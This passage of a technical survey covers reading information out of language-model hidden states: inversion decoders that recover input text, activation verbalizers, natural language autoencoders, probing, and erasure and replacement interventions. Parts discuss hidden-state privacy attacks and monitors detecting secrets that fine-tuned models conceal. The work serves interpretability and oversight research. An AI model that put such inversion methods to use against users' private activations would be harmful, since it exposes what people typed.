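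With no noise and the right weights, only the true text gives a mismatch of zero, so the prior makes no difference. SipIt works in this setting. With noise, the prior can outweigh the evidence from the hidden state. Suppose one candidate is 100 times as likely as another in ordinary English, but the observed hidden state matches the rarer one exactly. The decoder will choose the common one if the two candidates' hidden states are less than about 3σ apart.

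*LLM-Attack Suite* ran its decoder on hidden states from fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, searching with either the public or the fine-tuned version of the first six layers. Using the fine-tuned layers raised token recovery only from 94.20% to 94.81%, but raised exact recovery of passages from 13.71% to 20.23%. Qu and colleagues tested a fine-tuned version of Llama-65B without giving their decoder the changes that fine-tuning had made to the earlier layers. The decoder estimated those changes along with the text and still recovered 85.4% of tokens.

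The effect of the prior is clearest in Qu and colleagues' use of Llama-7B. They added its suggestions because the ten nearest tokens often lacked punctuation marks and words like "of", which are also the tokens a language model can guess most easily. A suggestion was used only if it matched the hidden state better than the alternatives. But when the true token was in neither the ten nearest tokens nor Llama-7B's suggestions, the method returned the best match among wrong answers, and the suggestions would tend to make that answer read well.

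To see what the hidden states contribute, we could give the decoder hidden states from a different text and count how many of the original tokens it still recovers. *LLM-Attack Suite* ran a similar control with training gradients. Adding gradients to the decoder's input raised token recovery from 94.20% to 97.38%. With gradients from the wrong texts, recovery was 93.91%, so the improvement depended on what the gradients contained.

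A trained decoder is harder to separate into parts, because it learns token frequencies, common phrases and the model's behaviour from the same examples and stores them in the same weights.

### Language models that describe hidden states

An activation verbalizer is a language model that receives hidden states from a target model and describes them or answers questions about them in English. Patchscopes, one of the simplest methods, inserts a single hidden state into a copy of the target model while the copy reads a question. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes the copy to answer questions about the hidden states of an entire text.

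Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether these methods reveal anything beyond the input text. They used questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. The target model read a text that mentioned the country, and the verbalizer had to name the currency from the hidden states. For comparison, they gave the same question and the original text to an ordinary copy of the model. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of question:

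| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input text only | 64% | 68% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

On average, neither verbalizer beat the text-only baseline, which had no access to the hidden states. LIT did better than the baseline on a few kinds of question, including, for Llama, which sport an athlete plays. Patchscopes did worst, even though it had one attempt for each layer where it could insert the hidden state.

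The verbalizer might therefore recover the input text and answer from that, a shortcut known as text inversion. To test whether this was feasible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states of Llama's layer 15. They then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama, which averaged 64%, the same as LIT. Reconstructions from only one hidden state were poorer, and answers based on them matched Patchscopes on about half of the question types.

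This result shows that token recovery plus general knowledge is enough to produce the verbalizers' scores, so the scores can't show that a verbalizer read anything else from the activations. It doesn't prove that verbalizers rely on text inversion.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

Li and colleagues then invented people with a home country, a favourite food and other traits, and fine-tuned a target model on their biographies. The verbalizer was not trained on the biographies, and it received hidden states from texts that didn't mention the traits, so information about the traits could come only from the target model.

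When the traits fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT named the country correctly 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the traits among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. LIT's answers then matched the stereotypical traits better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was probably recovering the name and guessing the rest. In a third version, with made-up countries and foods, both verbalizers scored zero.

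The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer on invented people whom the target had never encountered, and it still answered 12% to 50% of questions about them correctly. Those answers can't have come from the target. However, the verbalizer may not have remembered each person. Each trait had at most ten possible values, so picking one from a remembered list would often give the right answer.

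Some of the verbalizers' zero scores may occur because the hidden states don't contain the answer in a readable form. A target that has processed only a person's name may not retrieve their favourite food until someone asks about it. Linear probes also reached only 18% to 38% in a related test with at most ten possible answers per trait.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, responded to an earlier version of this criticism by training verbalizers on about a million varied examples. Some asked for the words just before or after the observed hidden states, so the training partly rewarded recovering neighbouring words. They then built their own set of 100 invented people with shuffled traits and gave each target model only a person's name. Across three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without the training to about 14% with it. Accuracy was 35% for Claude Haiku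 3.5, an Anthropic model, but the training made no clear difference there.

These scores are low, but neither the name nor a stereotype could have supplied the correct answers. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned targets didn't store the facts robustly, because they answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no versions. They also warn that their verbalizers often guess without indicating uncertainty.

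### Secrets that the text doesn't contain

A hidden state is a function of the input text and the model's weights. A verbalizer can therefore outperform a reader of the text only by reporting information that the weights added or a conclusion that the reader failed to draw from the text.

The clearest evidence that verbalizers can recover information that the weights added comes from models that were fine-tuned to hold secrets. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that only such secrets let a monitor with access to hidden states outperform one that reads the transcript. For example, a model fine-tuned to play Taboo hints at a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues' verbalizer named the word 21% of the time from prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

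*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran the same text through three Taboo models with different secrets, and the verbalizer gave three different answers. Text inversion can't explain this, because it would give the same answer each time.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, removed much of the text's contribution. They ran the same text through a Taboo model and the model it was fine-tuned from, subtracted one hidden state from the other, and gave the verbalizer only the difference. The verbalizer recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where the text contained only standard formatting and a generic instruction.

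The verbalizer's own knowledge is also an unlikely explanation in these tests, because nothing in its training links a particular Taboo model to its word. But these are fairly favourable cases, since the fine-tuning gave each model one narrow habit. On models fine-tuned to give bad advice, Blasi Núñez and colleagues got better results than a method that looked only at outputs, but worse results than the best existing methods for comparing two models. Text inversion remains a problem in less controlled tests. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) name it as a reason verbalizers are hard to evaluate in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, and they released a set of evaluations to help.

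### Checking a description by reconstruction

The verbalizers in the last two Taboo studies come from natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026. Each autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from the target model. A verbalizer writes a short description of a hidden state, and a reconstructor estimates the hidden state from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

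This resembles SipIt's test, in which a candidate text is right if running the model on it reproduces the hidden state. However, as Bazzani and Mossing (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeating the input text word for word would satisfy the training objective. The original method discourages this by first training the verbalizer on summaries of the text and then penalising it for moving too far from that style.

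A description can be false even when the reconstruction is close. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description only has to distinguish one hidden state from others, and a false sentence can do that if the reconstructor has learned what usually goes with it. For three Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states, but this score compares vectors and doesn't check whether the text is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) altered individual claims in descriptions from a Qwen autoencoder and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Some reconstructions depended on the wording of a false claim.

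Bazzani and Mossing repeated the comparison with a text-only baseline for traits that a text implies but doesn't state: the age group of a blog's author, the period when a book was written, and the native language of an essay's author. Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text, under almost every phrasing of the question. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the text and was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either input.

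The text therefore contained the answer, and whether the verbalizer beats a text-only baseline depends on the reader used for that baseline. Bazzani and Mossing interpret the result as a sign that Qwen3-8B represents these traits but can't report them when asked. Alternatively, the verbalizer may have learned to infer such traits during its own training, particularly if a stronger model wrote the summaries, as in the original method.

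Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction doesn't always mean more informative descriptions. The reconstructions kept improving over 500 rounds of training, but the descriptions became more useful for identifying a book's period only for the first 100 rounds, and then became less useful. They suggest that the verbalizer gradually replaced information about the period with details that helped more with reconstruction.

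## Interventions: does the model use what the decoder reads?

Probes, searches and verbalizers all work on a copy of the hidden state, so their scores don't depend on what the model does with the original. A decoder can therefore succeed by reading a direction that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses the token identity that a decoder recovers, researchers have to change the hidden state during the forward pass and measure how the output changes. They can remove that identity or replace it with another token's.

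### Readable but unused

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It turns a number x into three hidden values and adds them up with fixed weights:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

A probe can recover x perfectly from either h₁ or h₃. But h₁ has a weight of zero, so changing it has no effect on the output. The probes' scores don't show that the network uses only h₃.

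A transformer's unembedding matrix has far more rows than a hidden state has dimensions, so almost every direction that reaches the last layer has at least a small effect on the output. The important question is how large that effect is.

Networks can also retain information that is useless for their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe on one of these encoders still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on mixed tenses and 50% for chance. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. With random starting vectors, both scores fell to 63–64%.

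Their second experiment is closer to token recovery. An encoder had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random place in half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller encoders retained less of it, so irrelevant tokens may survive partly because the encoder has spare capacity. The encoders were LSTMs and simple sums of word vectors. The effect is probably stronger in a transformer, because residual connections carry each token's embedding forward unless some layer cancels it.

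### Removing a property step by step

A removal test has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property at one layer, and take its weight vectors as the directions to remove.
2. Project each direction out of the hidden states. For a direction w of length 1, this is h′ = h − (h · w) w.
3. Train a new probe on the changed hidden states. If it beats guessing, remove its directions too, and repeat until new probes fail.
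4. Run the rest of the model on the changed hidden states. Compare its loss or accuracy with the result of removing the same number of random directions.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this procedure on the last layer of BERT-base, which has 768 dimensions, and measured how often BERT's output layer then predicted the right word. The words were visible in the input, so this accuracy is itself a same-position recovery rate. It was about 94% before any removal. The table gives some of their results.

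| Property | Classes | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 19 | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 12 | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 45 | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
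| Grammatical relation | 41 | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not harm the output layer's predictions. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered their accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. The last row is nearly useless because removing any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the predictions.

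Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than they intended. They gave the output layer a learned vector for the correct tag and retrained that layer. Word accuracy rose to 97% for coarse parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too.

Information removed at one layer may return in later layers. When coarse part-of-speech information was removed from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The procedure only prevents linear probes from reading the property, so later layers can rebuild it from nonlinear traces or from clues at neighbouring words. A small effect on the output could therefore mean that the model rebuilt the information and used it.

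### Why removing the probe's direction is not enough

Many studies remove the probe's direction once and then measure the model's accuracy, without fitting a new probe to check whether the information is still recoverable. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, added this check for small transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models (a newer alternative to transformers) that had to track a running quantity. One task was parity, whether a string of bits so far contains an odd or even number of ones. After Jiang removed the first probe's direction, a new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the first's in 58 of 60 runs.

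A hidden state can contain two copies of the same value, h = (y, y), with the probe reading only the first. Removing the first copy makes the model's accuracy collapse if later layers use that copy, but has no effect on accuracy if they use the second. In both cases, a new probe can still read y from the second copy.

Jiang found both patterns. In a task that required counting open brackets, removing one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by close to a third, although the new probe still recovered the count perfectly. In the parity task and another that required combining permutations, removing one direction reduced accuracy by less than 5%, which suggested that the models hardly used the information. That conclusion was reversed when Jiang removed directions until probes failed or 100 of the 128 were gone. In nine of ten combinations of task and model, accuracy above chance then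 fell by 78% to 98%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

If removing one direction greatly reduces the model's performance, and removing random directions does little harm, that is evidence that later layers depend on the direction, but not that they need the property decoded from it. If performance barely changes, the model may be using another copy of that information.

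A model may still use a feature after removal has made it unreadable to a probe. In one run, Jiang removed 23 directions from a Mamba model's activations, after which a new probe read parity with only 51.4% accuracy, but the model solved the task as well as before. It may have used parity in a nonlinear form or computed it elsewhere.

A recovery curve can't show where the model uses the information either. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a pretrained 12-layer transformer, to count brackets. The probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

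### Removing as little as possible

Least-squares concept erasure makes the smallest possible change to the hidden states that prevents linear probes from reading a property. *LEACE* (2023) derives the method from a theorem that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess, under cross-entropy or any other convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average hidden state.

For a property with two classes, let m be the difference between the class means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The method then amounts to

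h′ = h − [a · (h − μ)] m, where a = Σ⁻¹m / (m · Σ⁻¹m)

The vector a measures how far a hidden state lies towards one class, and the formula subtracts that amount along m. Because a · m = 1, both class means end up at μ.

This explains Jiang's result. Projecting out a probe's direction w changes the difference between the means from m to m − (w · m) w, which is zero only if w and m are parallel. They usually aren't, because training also tilts w away from noisy directions. Some of the difference therefore remains, and a new probe can use it.

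*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE needs to remove at most one direction to erase a binary property. It also warns that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance when the class means are equal. Parity is binary, but Jiang's procedure removed an average of 66 to 100 directions, depending on the model. Running LEACE on the same models would help show how much of the damage came from losing parity and how much from losing other information in those directions.

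The choice of removal method can change the conclusion. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags. Iterative projection removed 360 dimensions without fully hiding the tags, and its effect was largest at layer 6. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, and its effect was largest at layer 11. The paper also removed part-of-speech information before every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The older method alone would therefore have overstated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

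### Why token identity is harder to remove

Removing a property with k classes can take up to k − 1 directions, which is 1 for a binary property and 17 for the 18 tags. Token identity in Llama-2-7b has 32,000 classes, but the hidden states have only 4,096 dimensions. If the tokens' average hidden states span the whole space, as 32,000 vectors almost certainly do, the only linear map that makes these averages equal sends every hidden state to the same vector. This follows from the theorem in *LEACE*, although the paper doesn't discuss tokens. The intervention would erase all the information in the hidden states, and so would the control that removes equally many random directions.

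Partial removal isn't much more promising. In the simplified model from the theory section, a linear probe can recover about two in three tokens from about 100 dimensions when the token's trace is half as long as the noise. Lowering recovery further would require removing nearly 4,000 of the 4,096 directions.

An intervention can instead remove fewer distinctions. Hiding which of 100 chosen tokens is present requires removing at most 99 directions, and hiding whether the token is "bit" requires removing one. Elazar and colleagues did something similar with parts of speech, this time masking the target words. Removing the distinction between determiners (such as "the") and all other words lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.0% to 51.0%, while removing the distinction between nouns and other words lowered it only to 55.8%.

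Another alternative takes advantage of the fact that we always know the input token. We can subtract the token's own average:

h′ = h − (μᵥ − μ)

Here μᵥ is the average hidden state for token v. The edit makes all the token averages equal, so by the theorem a linear probe can't beat guessing, and it doesn't remove any dimensions. It needs enough examples of each token to estimate the average, which is a problem for rare tokens. The edit also leaves nonlinear traces, and in an injective model some decoder can almost certainly still recover the token.

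None of these methods can separate a token's identity from everything that depends on it. Subtracting the average for "bit" also removes the information that the word is usually a past-tense verb, that it has to do with teeth, and that "the" often follows it. If the loss rises, the model must have been using something about the token, but it might have used only a few of its properties.

### Replacing one token with another

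Replacement tests make a more specific prediction. To turn "dog" into "cat" at one position, we can add the difference between their averages:

h′ = h + μ_cat − μ_dog

We can also run the model on the sentence with "cat", so we know what the output should become. Suppose we make the swap at "dog" in "The dog bit" and look at the prediction after "bit". If it moves most of the way towards the prediction for "The cat bit", later layers must be using what we changed to identify the animal. General damage would be unlikely to move the output towards that target. A failed swap is harder to interpret, because earlier layers may already have copied "dog" to the position of "bit".

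The clearest published success involves a name's position rather than its identity. Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to choose the other name. Makelov and colleagues searched the hidden state after layer 8 for a single direction that contains this signal, then replaced the value along that direction with the value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order.

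This made the model choose the wrong name 75% of the time. Replacing the whole hidden state did so only 55% of the time. A direction calculated from how the later heads assign their attention, without optimising for the model's answer, had a similar but weaker effect, at 45%. This agreement strengthens the case that the model uses the signal, because the calculation started from the components that would have to read it.

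### Induction heads: a neighbouring token that the model reads

Induction heads show a model using a neighbouring token that it has stored in a hidden state. Elhage and colleagues found them in small transformers that had two attention layers and no MLPs. If a text contains "plasma torch" and later "plasma" again, these heads help the model predict "torch". It takes two steps:

1. At the first "torch", a previous-token head in the first layer copies information about "plasma" into the hidden state.
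2. At the second "plasma", an induction head in the second layer gives most of its attention to positions whose hidden state contains "plasma" as the preceding token. It finds "torch" there and raises the score for "torch" as the next token.

The second step works only if the hidden state at "torch" encodes the token before it in a form the induction head can read. Elhage and colleagues traced this connection through the weights of the two heads. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, so knowledge of English phrases can't explain the prediction.

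A neighbour probe might still read "plasma" from different directions than the induction head does, especially since a head reads through matrices of much lower rank than a full-size probe. To test this, we could replace "plasma" with "welding" along the probe's directions at "torch" and leave the rest of the text unchanged. If the induction head uses those directions, its attention at the second "plasma" should move away from "torch". If that second "plasma" were "welding" instead, the attention there should move towards "torch". These results would link what the probe reads to a known use of the neighbour, but only for copying repeated text.

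### Directions that affect the loss

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* compared the directions that distinguish prompts with the directions that affect the loss, and also ran a projection test. It calculated the 128 directions in which small changes to the hidden state halfway through each model most affect the next-token loss. It then either kept only those directions or removed them, and ran the remaining layers. The table gives the median change in the predicted distribution, measured by KL divergence in nats, where 0 means no change.

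| Model | Width | Share of width in 128 directions | Keeping only the 128 | Removing the 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 16.7% | 2.97 | 5.85 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 8.0% | 4.26 | 7.01 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 6.3% | 3.05 | 0.006 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 3.1% | 5.29 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 2.5% | 10.54 | 0.201 |

In GPT-2, removing the most sensitive directions did more damage than removing everything else. In the newer models, removing them did almost no damage, the opposite of what you would expect from their sensitivity to small changes.

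Part of the reversal comes from comparing different shares of each model's width. In GPT-2 Small, removing only 32 directions (4.2% of the width) raised the loss by 2.28 nats, while keeping only those directions raised it by 5.18. That is the same order as for Mistral-7B, although removal still raises the loss far more in GPT-2 Small. The share can't explain all of the reversal, because GPT-2 XL and TinyLlama are fairly close in width and gave opposite results. The paper links the difference to architecture and training.

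For the largest models, the 128 directions may not be the sensitive ones. The paper estimated them from 200 short texts per model, and they accounted for more than 99% of the loss gradients' squared length in that sample. But directions estimated from one set of 200 texts accounted for only 5% to 7% on another set, compared with about 3% expected for random directions. The small effect of removing them is therefore close to what we would expect from removing 128 random directions. The smaller models had 2,000 texts each, which is better, but the paper recommends using many more texts than the model has dimensions.

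These results don't show that decoders read directions the model ignores. Across the ten models, the 128 directions contained about as much of the distance between prompts as 128 random directions would. At Mistral-7B's width, removing them leaves about 98% of that distance, so the prompts remain distinguishable and the predictions are preserved. The paper's comparison of prompt-separating and loss-sensitive directions used the same kind of gradient sample, so it probably understates how well the two sets match in the largest models.

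### How interventions can mislead

Removing or replacing part of a hidden state can produce a vector that the model would never produce. Later layers may process it badly even if they don't use the missing information, or they may correct it. For this reason, *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* treats its projection results as descriptive. Removing random directions is only a partial control, because hidden states often vary much less along them than along a probe's direction. Jiang also removed random directions with about the same variance as the probe's. This eliminated at most 0.4% of accuracy above chance, so the larger drops depended on which direction was removed, not just on the size of the change.

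Backup pathways cause the opposite error. Makelov and colleagues note that normally inactive components can take over when researchers disable another component. Information about a token is also stored at many positions, so removing "dog" from its own hidden state may do little harm if the hidden state at "bit" already contains a copy, even when the model would normally have used the original.

A replacement can also succeed through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. In the three-value network above, suppose that x is 1 and that we want the output for x = 5. The hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and the one for 5 is (5, 0, 5). If we replace only the component along the direction (1, 1, 0), we get

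(3, 2, 1), with output 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The output is what a successful replacement should give, but h₃, the only value that carries x to the output, is still 1. The direction combines h₁, which varies with x but doesn't affect the output, with h₂, which can affect the output but is always zero without an intervention. Replacing the component along this direction uses the variation in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero.

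Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They searched for a direction inside the MLP of layer 8 that would make the model prefer the wrong name. Replacing only the value along that direction closed 47% of the gap between the two names' scores, but replacing all of the MLP's activations slightly widened the gap. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the MLP's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. The same check barely reduced the effect of the direction they had found in the hidden state after layer 8. They argue that replacements in the hidden state are less prone to this illusion than replacements inside an MLP.

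### The capacity problem returns

Researchers often have to learn which part of a hidden state to replace, and the method they use to learn this can be as powerful as any decoder. In causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm the model might follow and train an alignment map, an invertible function that turns hidden states into the algorithm's variables. They then swap one variable between two inputs, convert the result back into a hidden state and check whether the model's output changes in the same way as the algorithm's.

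Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, this test succeeds for practically any algorithm and any network that solves the task. One of their main assumptions is injectivity, meaning that a hidden state determines the whole input. A sufficiently powerful map can then work out the input, calculate the answer the algorithm would give, and choose a hidden state that makes the model output that answer. The map computes the answer itself, just as a large MLP probe can add two numbers that the model has only stored.

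The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps of up to eight layers on the task with the two names. These maps made Pythia language models behave as the algorithm predicted on 100% of held-out examples, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Simpler maps became sufficient as the language models were trained further. A linear map came close to perfect only on a fully trained model, so its success is much better evidence about the model than a nonlinear map's success.

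For token swaps, the difference between two tokens' average activations is safer than a learned map because it isn't trained to produce the desired output. A learned map needs a control, and Sutter and colleagues note that other researchers have already adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task to causal tests. For tokens, we could train the same kind of map to make a swap from "dog" to "cat" produce the output for "plasma", with equally arbitrary targets for other pairs. If the map learned these swaps as easily as the real ones, its success on the real ones would be weak evidence about what the model uses.
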